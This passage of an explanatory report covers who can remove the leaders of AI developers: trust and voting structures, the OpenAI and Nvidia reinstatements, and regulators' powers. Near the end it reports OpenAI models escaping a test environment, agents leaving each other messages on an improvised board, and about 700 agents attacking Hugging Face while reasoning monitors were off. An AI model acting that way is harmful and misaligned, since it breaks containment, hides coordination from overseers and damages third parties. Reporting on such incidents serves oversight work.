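The protections that Anthropic described in 2023 entitled the trust only to advance notice of certain major actions, though Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Loops, who read the charter in force just before the offering, thinks the notice is meant to let the trust act through its directors. If so, the trust's power to stop a decision depends on the same four votes as its power to dismiss Amodei.

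### Who can overrule the trust?

From the start, Anthropic let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called this a "failsafe" for an experimental design and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one of the two ways to make such a change before November 2025 required 75 percent of votes. Reports published before the share offering put the later threshold at 85 percent.

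Those figures are a poor guide to who holds power now, because the founders have a new voting share. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust together with the employees. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes only on special matters. The number of votes each employee gets depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

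Without the employees' special votes, an 85 percent requirement would still protect the trust fairly well. The founders, with 61.3 percent, would need another 23.7 points, or about three-fifths of all the other ordinary votes. If employees voted as a separate group, the outcome would depend much more on whether they supported the chief executive. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Altman. Anthropic's employees could show the same loyalty in a formal vote, without threatening to resign.

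When Class F lapses, Class E will lapse with it, but the trust's share has no expiry date. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so public shareholders could not replace all their elected directors at once. A chief executive who was not a founder would have much less protection from the trust than Amodei has.

### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI develop AI inside larger companies, where the head of the AI work and the head of the company can be different people. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, could replace him without a shareholder vote. Zuckerberg could also replace whoever leads Meta's AI laboratory. An outsider might therefore get the head of AI at these companies replaced without anyone challenging the chief executive.

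At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' shares carry ten votes each and ordinary voting shares carry one. If a founder owns a fraction f of the voting shares, all of them with ten votes, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's share of the vote is:

10f / (10f + 1 − f)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes with more than 1/11 of the shares, or about 9 percent. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 percent of Meta's shares and has about 60 percent of its votes. Meta's directors could dismiss him, but he could then vote them out and have a new board reappoint him.

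Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half of its shareholder votes, and both sit on the board. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, owns few voting shares, so he depends on the founders' support much as an ordinary chief executive depends on a large shareholder's. His dismissal is easier to imagine than Zuckerberg's because Page and Brin would not be removing themselves from the job. If the two founders disagreed, other shareholders could decide the vote.

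Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and dominant shareholder. The company's 2026 share offering concentrated power in his hands, while Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven people, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Much as at Meta, the person SpaceX's directors would have to dismiss can replace them.

Even when one shareholder controls the votes, stock exchange rules generally require a company to have an audit committee of independent directors. These directors can investigate, refuse to approve the accounts, or resign and publicly explain why. These steps may embarrass a controlling founder or alert a regulator, but the founder still decides whether to leave.

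Founders were hard to remove even at the newly public companies that Leone and Liu studied. Investors often accept founders' control willingly. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that went public with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This helps explain why investors haven't ended founder control, but it doesn't show that such control raises returns, because the most promising companies can most easily demand it.

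### Should investors be able to end a guardian's power?

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are mission guardians, bodies with power over a company's board and a duty to its mission rather than to investors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper described by Gioino, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue that a guardian nobody can remove is dangerous even to its own mission.

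When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let a group of independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold investments in Unilever. The next year Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

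Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where most of the directors who dismissed Altman soon lost their seats and he got his job back. He thinks the 2025 restructuring left the guardians no more constrained than before. In his view, the current directors are unlikely to do anything drastic soon, because Altman chose them, but their successors might. At Anthropic, a large majority of investors could end the trust. Fried argues that this makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who fear losing their power will use it cautiously.

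The opposite objection is that such a trust can do little when it matters most. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by HeadTopics, thinks Anthropic's trust can hold the company to account on safety only up to a point. Gioino suggests that the trust may be irrelevant under real pressure because it can be ended.

Suppose a guardian wants to dismiss a successful founder because it thinks the founder is taking reckless risks. Investors expect the dismissal to cost a fraction d of the company's value V. Ending the guardian's power would cost them c, in legal fees, departing staff and damage to the company's reputation. If they care only about money and can act together, they will end it when:

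d × V > c

The Standard reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic. If investors thought losing the founder would reduce that by 2 percent, they would expect to lose $30 billion, and c is unlikely to be that large. The better the founder is at making money, the larger d becomes, so the guardian's threat is least credible against the most profitable founders, whom other checks also fail to restrain.

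Investors are poorly placed to judge a guardian's objection to a founder, though Fried could argue that this is how it should work, since the guardian can be wrong and investors have good reason to be careful. Anthropic justified the trust in 2023 by arguing that AI could do enormous harm to people who have no contract with the company and no say in it. Those losses do not appear in d. If the guardian objects to a founder because of risks to the public, investors who count only their own losses will keep the founder even when the guardian is right.

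A guardian that investors cannot remove is not necessarily more effective. OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff and investors who opposed them made them give way without needing a vote. A secure seat does not protect a guardian from the collapse of the company it oversees. Fried's objection is therefore strongest where a founder could leave and take most of the staff.

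The experience of three companies cannot settle the dispute. The guardians at two of them failed even though investors had no way to end their power, and nobody has tested the guardians at the third. At Ben & Jerry's, the guardians were not even trying to dismiss an executive. Unilever later dismissed the Ben & Jerry's chief executive, and the brand's independent directors could not prevent it.

Fried's defence of Anthropic also dates from June 2026, before the public learned that the founders held 50.1 percent of the votes. If those votes count towards the majority needed to end the trust, outside investors can no longer end it on their own. The trustees would then have more to fear from the founders than from outside investors. Investors who had lost faith in a founder might want the trust to dismiss that founder, but be unable to protect it from the other founders. The trust would have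 its best chance of dismissing Amodei if at least four of the seven founders also wanted him gone, because they could stop the others from using Class F to protect him.

The table compares the five companies.

| Company | Who elects and removes the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who could undo the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation, for every seat | The company's board | The foundation, by replacing the directors |
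| Anthropic | The trust for three seats, and for a fourth with the nominating committee's consent; the founders' votes decide the other three | The board, with four votes | The founders and employees, by overruling the trust |
| Alphabet (Google) | Shareholders; Page and Brin together have most votes | The board | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| Meta | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has most votes | The board | Zuckerberg |
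| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders; Musk dominates the vote | The board | Musk |

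## What happened when technology boards removed their chief executives?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back four days later. Nvidia's board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation in November 2026 and reinstated him after eleven days. Unlike Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, neither man had the votes to replace the directors. Both boards yielded to pressure from people with no formal say in the matter, including employees, investors, a business partner and, in Nvidia's case, the President of the United States.

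### OpenAI, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the charity that controlled OpenAI voted to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who lost his position as chairman and resigned that day.

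The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She soon began trying to bring Altman back, and they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Meanwhile, Altman had set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco. His phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day, according to a New Yorker article that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

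Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. On 20 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026). They wanted the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. They also had money at stake, because buyers might now withdraw from a planned sale of some of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

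Murati signed first, although she had told the directors about problems with Altman's management. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, signed too. Both details come from *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

A lawyer for the company also argued that the directors would breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart, which Toner later called an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Toner replied that even OpenAI's collapse could be "consistent with the mission", according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. She had a legal point, since a charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose and not to investors. But Microsoft's offer greatly weakened this argument in practice. If the staff left, they would build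 the same kind of models at a company that the charity did not control.

On the night of 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined the board.

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, and that Altman's conduct had not made it necessary. Altman then rejoined the board. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley object that OpenAI has not explained how the firm reached this view or shared the firm's report inside or outside the company. Without the report, others cannot check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

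### What the people involved said later

Toner has given much the same explanation several times. On a 2024 podcast, covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she said that all four directors had concluded they could not believe what Altman told them. She complained, for example, that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. According to The Decoder, Taylor and Summers replied that the model behind it had been available for eight months and that nobody could have foreseen the product's success. That is a fair answer about ChatGPT, but it does not address her wider complaint. In an interview for SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, published in January 2026, Toner said the board had not received the information it needed to do its job.

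In 2026, several people involved in Altman's dismissal testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion from a charity to a business. Murati testified that Altman had once told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that he had not been telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Other former executives and directors also claimed that he had misled or lied to them. The Irish Times reports that Altman told the jury he believed he was a truthful person, though he was sure there had been times when he was not.

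Musk runs a competing AI company, and some of the witnesses had fallen out with Altman, so their accounts call for some caution. But Murati's example shows why "trust, not safety" is too simple a summary. Directors who do not test models themselves rely on executives to tell them whether anyone has, so they cannot oversee safety if they cannot believe the chief executive about a safety review.

Murati still thinks she was right to help bring Altman back. She told a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. An insider can therefore distrust a chief executive, give the board evidence against him and still oppose his removal when the company's survival seems to depend on him.

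### Nvidia, November 2026

Nvidia mainly makes chips that other companies use to train and run AI models. Its crisis did not start with a finding by a supervisor or auditor. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials had concluded that a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset. The Financial Times then reported that Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, had been in a relationship with the former executive. China called the intelligence allegation groundless, and the US attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion.

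Part of the problem for the directors was what Huang had told them. Nvidia's general counsel asked him on 7 November whether he had had the relationship, and he confirmed it. Nine days earlier, according to Business Standard, he had described Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed as "completely normal". The Korea Times reports in *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026) that he later testified he had not volunteered this relationship, or another with a senior Nvidia executive, to the board.

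The board opened an investigation on 8 November, accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November and announced it the next day. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. On 17 November the chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". The next day he told employees that the board had accepted the resignation because of Huang's "lack of candour".

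Pressure to bring Huang back was already building by then. Two fund managers who together held about $2.1 billion of Nvidia's shares had asked the directors to keep his return possible, though one also warned against a hasty decision under political pressure. An open letter called "Stand With Jensen" eventually drew more than 200,000 signatures. According to Observer, the organisers identified about 10,000 signatories as Nvidia employees. That would be perhaps a quarter of the workforce.

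On Friday 20 November the shares fell nearly 14 percent, to $125.53. On Sunday President Trump publicly asked the board to rehire Huang. The directors agreed that afternoon after a few hours of discussion that excluded Kress and other top executives, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Mint. Some possible successors had also ruled themselves out. Nvidia announced the unanimous decision on 23 November, and the shares closed 31.5 percent higher that day.

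Trump's influence is disputed. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Trump said the directors were easy to convince once the share price started falling, while Huang denies that the president put pressure on them. Huang testified that Vice President JD Vance had offered the board access to officials who could give assurances about national security. IBTimes UK's *'Vance Called Me'* points out that his testimony does not establish whether Vance spoke to the directors himself.

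NVIDIA's own statement is better evidence. It said the board had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" that made it confident Huang's return posed no national security risk. The board had still refused to take him back after the open letter and Trump's first friendly remarks. It changed its mind only after the shares fell on Friday and the government intervened over the weekend. The two events were too close together to tell whether either alone would have been enough.

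Nvidia's board declared itself satisfied with Huang's candour before its independent directors had finished investigating whether a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, said the directors had "proven they're not independent", according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia board's Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say* (2026). Levine helps manage pension funds that hold about five million Nvidia shares, which gained almost $200 million on the day of the decision he criticised.

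Long service may also have tied some directors to Huang. The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* notes that four of the ten joined in the 1990s and a fifth is the former head of Nvidia's longtime law firm. But the same directors had accepted his resignation less than two weeks before reinstating him, so their ties to him do not explain both decisions.

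The reversal may not be final. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that members of both parties attacked Huang at a Senate hearing on 3 December, and that one Republican called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, plan more hearings, and California's attorney general is investigating. The board has also set up a committee on export controls and created the post of chief compliance officer, so the scandal may change Nvidia's internal oversight even if Huang stays.

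### Intel, August 2025

President Trump tried to remove the chief executive of Intel, another chipmaker. On 7 August 2025 he called on Lip-Bu Tan to resign immediately, describing him as "highly conflicted" because of his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan kept his job. Nadella, the computer maker Michael Dell and Jensen Huang all appealed to Trump or his aides on Tan's behalf, according to people TechSpot cites. Trump began to praise Tan after they met at the White House on 11 August. Later that month the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel.

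Trump's demand that Tan resign was not based on a formal finding, and he could drop it at any time. Intel's board had little reason to dismiss Tan before finding out whether Trump would change his mind, and he did so four days later, after a friendly meeting with Tan. A meeting like that could not have lifted the Federal Reserve's growth cap on Wells Fargo.

The stake also gave the government a financial reason to side with investors who like a chief executive. An official who demands that executive's removal may lower the value of the government's shares.

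### How a removal is undone

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from removal to return | 4 days | 11 days |
| Employees | Over 700 of about 770 threatened to leave | About 10,000 signed an open letter, by the organisers' count |
| Investors | Pressed for Altman's return | Sold shares; some asked the board to leave a return possible |
| Refuge for the executive | Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and the staff | No comparable offer |
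| Government | No known part | The president and vice president worked for Huang's return |
| Directors afterwards | Three of the four who dismissed Altman left | The chairman kept his post |

A threat to leave is much stronger when employees make it together. Suppose that each of 770 employees would leave only if at least half of the others did. Nobody would go first, and a board that dealt with them separately might lose no one. A public letter solves this problem by showing everyone how many have signed. It also pressures employees who have doubts, since the chief executive may soon return and will know who didn't sign.

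If a regulator's order barred the chief executive from returning, employees could no longer get their leader back by threatening to leave. This would weaken the threat, but some might still leave out of anger or loyalty, and competitors would be glad to hire them. Those departures could still damage the company. The order would help less if employees thought a mass departure could persuade the regulator to relent.

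A customer or partner can make employees' threat to quit believable by offering to hire them all. Microsoft could do this especially well because it already had the computers and the rights to use OpenAI's technology. An order that only required Altman to leave OpenAI would therefore have let him run the same project at Microsoft, while an industry-wide ban, like the one in American banking, would have prevented this.

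Investors' influence depends on how much value they think the executive adds. Nvidia's market value had fallen by about $2.7 trillion since 6 October, but losing Huang explains only part of that, because the decline began three weeks before the first press report and investors also feared an AI bubble. The 31.5 percent jump in the share price on his return is a better guide to his effect. If the shares were worth 100 without him and 131.5 with him, his absence lowered their value by about 24 percent (31.5 / 131.5).

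Even this estimate could be wrong in either direction. If investors had already given Huang a 30 percent chance of returning, the price of 100 partly reflected that chance. The value N with no prospect of his return would then satisfy:

0.3 × 131.5 + 0.7 × N = 100

N is about 86.5, so the loss would be 34 percent instead of 24 percent. But investors also learned from the announcement that senior officials were friendly to Nvidia and saw no security risk in Huang. That news would have raised the share price somewhat whoever was in charge.

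A binding order would not prevent a loss of this size, but it would take the decision away from the board. Shareholders who wanted it reversed would have to persuade the regulator, a court or the legislature instead of the directors, which is usually slower. If the regulator only advised the board to dismiss the executive, the directors would face the same pressure as Nvidia's did.

An order is least useful when the government wants the executive to stay. In 2012, British officials pressed Barclays' directors to part with their chief executive. American officials instead reassured Nvidia's directors about a chief executive who had already left. Nvidia had good reason to value the government's goodwill, because the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating it at the time and other parts of the government controlled whether it could sell chips abroad.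 A regulator who wanted Huang out would have had to defy the president and might soon have lost the job.

### Was OpenAI's board powerless or just badly prepared?

The journalist Kara Swisher called OpenAI's directors "a clod of a board" and thought they had no legitimate reason to question Altman's honesty. Marcus replies in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* that the evidence has increasingly supported the directors. They could have been right about Altman and still have handled his dismissal badly.

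There is strong evidence that OpenAI's directors prepared poorly. Sutskever had collected about seventy pages of Slack messages to support his complaints, but the board published nothing that employees could use to judge them. It also appointed Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would support the decision. Toner later testified, in effect, that Murati had waited to see which side would prevail without realising that her own choice would decide it. If the directors had secured her support first and given specific examples, fewer employees might have signed the letter, and Microsoft's offer would have been less of a threat.

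But the board had reasons for secrecy. Sutskever sent his evidence as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman, according to Zvi's summary of the New Yorker article. Consulting Microsoft or more employees would have given Altman time to organise his supporters. His power therefore explains some of the poor preparation.

Nvidia's board avoided some of these mistakes. The chairman told staff why Huang had gone, and senior leaders joined Kress, the interim leader, on stage to show that the company was moving on. Kress publicly supported the decision and said Huang would not return. The board still gave way within days, which suggests that clear reasons and a cooperative interim leader are not enough.

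Nvidia's board was also not fully prepared. Its first announcement gave no reason for the resignation, and it had no permanent successor ready. Huang had over 50 direct reports and no succession plan, which Zvi, in *AI #194*, interprets as a deliberate attempt to make himself impossible to fire. It may just have been his management style, but the effect was much the same. The board might have held out longer if it had insisted years earlier on fewer direct reports and a trained deputy.

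### Removals that lasted

People remember the OpenAI and Nvidia cases because the removals were reversed, so these cases do not show how often removals fail. Other technology companies have lost chief executives for good. Mark Hurd resigned from Hewlett-Packard in August 2010 after an inquiry into his relationship with a contractor and his expenses, and Oracle made him a president a month later. Brian Krzanich left Intel in June 2018 over a past relationship with an employee.

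Travis Kalanick resigned as head of Uber in June 2017 after five large investors demanded it. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for his return, but he did not get the job back. At OpenAI and Nvidia, by contrast, investors mostly wanted the chief executive back or at least wanted to keep that possibility open. Investors' support may therefore matter more than a petition, but it is not always decisive. Hewlett-Packard's shares fell about 8 percent on the first trading day after Hurd's resignation, and the board still didn't rehire him.

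Early judgements can also be wrong. A week before Mint published *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up*, the same columnist had welcomed Huang's removal as a sign of proper accountability. A researcher counting removals would have recorded a success on 17 November and a failure on 23 November, when the board's investigation and several government inquiries were still unfinished.

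## Could a regulator force a change of leadership at an AI developer?

No authority can order an AI developer to replace its chief executive simply because it runs dangerous experiments. The Securities and Exchange Commission can ask a court to bar an executive from listed companies, but only for securities fraud. Other authorities can fine developers, sue them or hold back their models, which may give a developer a reason to replace its chief executive. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, at least five American authorities began inquiries. None of these inquiries is publicly known to have led to a senior executive losing their job.

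### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission its own powers over companies that supply general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

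Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model or giving misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Directors who valued their chief executive could pay that once and keep them in the job. The losses from an order to withdraw a model from Europe would grow every month, but the company could still sell the model elsewhere.

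All these measures apply to the company. The act contains no fit-and-proper test for executives and no power to dismiss them. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may have no authority over much of what went wrong at OpenAI in July.

### California's and New York's AI safety laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

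Developers write the plan themselves, so they have some control over what the state can hold them to. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes OpenAI's May 2026 plan as a weaker version of the company's older safety policy. The new plan largely covers models that outsiders can use, whereas the older policy also covers models inside the company. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking the new plan, but not for breaking a promise that appears only in the older policy.

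New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That department vets the people who run the banks it charters, but the act does not give it power to vet the people who run AI developers.

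### The attorneys general of California and Delaware

OpenAI is unusual among AI developers because a charity controls it. State attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the people a Delaware charity is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes those people, in OpenAI's case, as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, oversees charitable assets in his state. In October 2025, both agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, in return for commitments about how the company would be run.

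The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives Attorney General Rob Bonta regular access to OpenAI but no say in who leads it. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's directors must be available twice a year. The foundation must also give him 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint the company's directors. If the two sides disagree about the terms, a San Francisco court decides.

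Bonta's strongest leverage under the agreement may be the possibility of reopening the restructuring. He agreed not to object to it on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material, and he reserved all his rights. If he could show that OpenAI had misled him, he might try to reopen the deal, which would alarm investors far more than a fine. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from Musk's lawsuit, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). But a court might hesitate to undo a restructuring that investors had since relied on.

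Charity law has helped to force out a chief executive before. In August 2020 New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association, a charity registered in the state, and asked the court to remove its leader, Wayne LaPierre, for spending its money on himself and his associates. LaPierre resigned in January 2024, days before the trial. A jury then found against him, and a judge barred him from paid posts at the association for ten years.

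The same approach would be harder at OpenAI. California law lets the attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's directors for dishonesty or gross abuse of authority, but the provision is written for charities formed in California, and OpenAI's charity is incorporated in Delaware. Altman is a director of the charity and chief executive of the company beneath it. Even if a court removed some of the charity's directors, their successors would still have to appoint a company board willing to dismiss him as chief executive.

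LaPierre's case also concerned personal enrichment, which is easier to prove than carelessness about safety. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, says that Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. If a court found that he had improperly favoured those companies, the case would resemble LaPierre's more closely than one about the intrusions would.

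### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC comes closest to having the power to remove a company's leaders. Under section 21(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, it can ask a court to bar a person who has committed securities fraud, and whose conduct shows unfitness, from serving as an officer or director of a company that files public reports. A bar would therefore force out an executive of Anthropic or SpaceX, which have listed their shares, but not yet one at OpenAI, which is still preparing to list.

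In March 2018, Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, settled fraud charges by giving up her voting control and accepting a ten-year bar on serving as an officer or director of a public company. Theranos was private, so she could remain its chief executive, and did until prosecutors charged her in June. Giving up voting control would matter just as much at an AI developer controlled by its founder.

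Even at a listed company, the SEC may settle without barring an executive. In September 2018 it sued Elon Musk for falsely claiming to have secured the money to take Tesla private, and asked a court to bar him from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Two days later he agreed to give up the chairmanship for three years and pay $20 million, but he remained chief executive. A full bar would have required more litigation and might have hurt the shareholders the SEC was trying to protect.

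An executive who assured investors that tests were secure while knowing otherwise might be committing securities fraud, though unsafe testing alone is not. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look into Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that on 14 October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. If the FTC finds a breach, such an inquiry usually ends in an order that tells the company how to behave and exposes it to large fines if it disobeys.

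The FTC can also bind individual executives. After a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, a 2023 FTC order required its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up security programmes at certain companies he might run in future. In 2022, at the request of the FTC and seven states, a federal court banned Martin Shkreli from the drug industry for life for illegally blocking competitors to a drug whose price he had raised steeply, about six years after he had resigned as chief executive. An industry ban is therefore possible, but the FTC would need strong evidence of an executive's own misconduct, and the ban might come long after the executive had left.

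The table compares these authorities.

| Authority | Could it remove a chief executive? | Its other main powers |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | No | Restrict or withdraw models; fine up to 3% of turnover |
| California, under SB 53 | No | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | No | From 2027, seek up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Attorneys general, as charity supervisors | Only indirectly, through a court and the foundation | Enforce the 2025 commitments; challenge the restructuring |
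| SEC | Through a court, after fraud, at listed companies | Seek fines or limits on a founder's votes |
| FTC | Only in exceptional cases, through a court or settlement | Impose long-lasting orders on companies and executives |

### Holding back a model

The US government can put pressure on a developer without any of these powers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to let officials examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Officials could also help choose the first customers. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, and Altman praised it the same evening.

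Three weeks later, officials limited early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers and approved each one individually, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist* (2026). Altman told staff he had not expected such tight limits. OpenAI complied, but said publicly that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". Its compliance with a voluntary scheme it disliked suggests that a developer may need to keep the government's goodwill, much as Barclays needed to keep its regulators' confidence.

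A government that can delay a product could in principle use the delay to demand new management. The Federal Reserve's growth cap on Wells Fargo probably helped to end Tim Sloan's time as chief executive. But the cap was a binding order with no end date, imposed after years of misconduct. The vetting of GPT-5.6 Sol was a time-limited preview that any developer with a similar model could expect. Nobody presented it as a judgement on Altman, so replacing him would not have ended it sooner.

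Suppose a restriction costs a developer r a month, and a new chief executive would shorten it by m months. If dismissing the current one would reduce the company's value V by a fraction d, directors who think only of money will do it when:

r × m > d × V

Suppose, using invented figures, that the company is worth $1 trillion, that dismissing its leader would cost it 2 percent of that, or $20 billion, and that the restriction costs it $2 billion a month. The dismissal would save money only if it shortened the restriction by more than ten months. A 30-day review is too short for that, however strict it is. An open-ended halt could last long enough, but the directors would also have to believe that the regulator would lift it sooner under someone else.

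Delay may hurt an AI developer more than it hurts a bank. Wells Fargo could still earn money from its existing loans during the seven years the cap lasted. OpenAI could keep selling its older models, but customers can move to a competitor's better one. If a new model would lead its competitors for four months, a developer that spends one of those months waiting for a review loses a quarter of that lead. A regulator could therefore exert more pressure in less time, unless it restricted every developer equally. In that case none would fall behind, and the directors would have less reason to act.

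Customers may direct their complaints at the government rather than the developer. When the FAA limited Boeing's production, airlines complained to Boeing's directors. By contrast, IBTimes UK reports that an AI legal start-up sued the government after losing access to Anthropic's Fable model, whose release was restricted. Customers are more likely to press for new management if they think the developer's own failings caused the restriction.

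The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation has already used its power to hold back models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance, according to the coalition Not For Private Gain. The coalition found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has any staff of its own. A part-time committee without its own staff can postpone a release until it gets an answer, but it would struggle to show that a particular executive had caused a problem.

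The federal government may not want to use its leverage against a chief executive. IBTimes UK cites reports that OpenAI and the White House have discussed a government stake in the company. As a shareholder, the government would lose money if it held back OpenAI's models for long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman is one of four officials leading a new "Super Intelligence Force", whose stated aim is to keep America ahead in AI. Like many bank supervisors, he now has a mandate that can conflict with safety.

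### The 2026 intrusions as a test

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how far existing powers extend. In May 2026, models that OpenAI was training escaped their test environment and reached the internet. Agents running separate tasks also began leaving each other messages on an improvised board. Not For Private Gain reconstructs what happened next from OpenAI's disclosures. On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed a server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its tests. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, stealing credentials and copying private code.

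OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. It later admitted that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

The American authorities responded in stages:

- In August a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could control it. Alabama then opened an investigation, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026).
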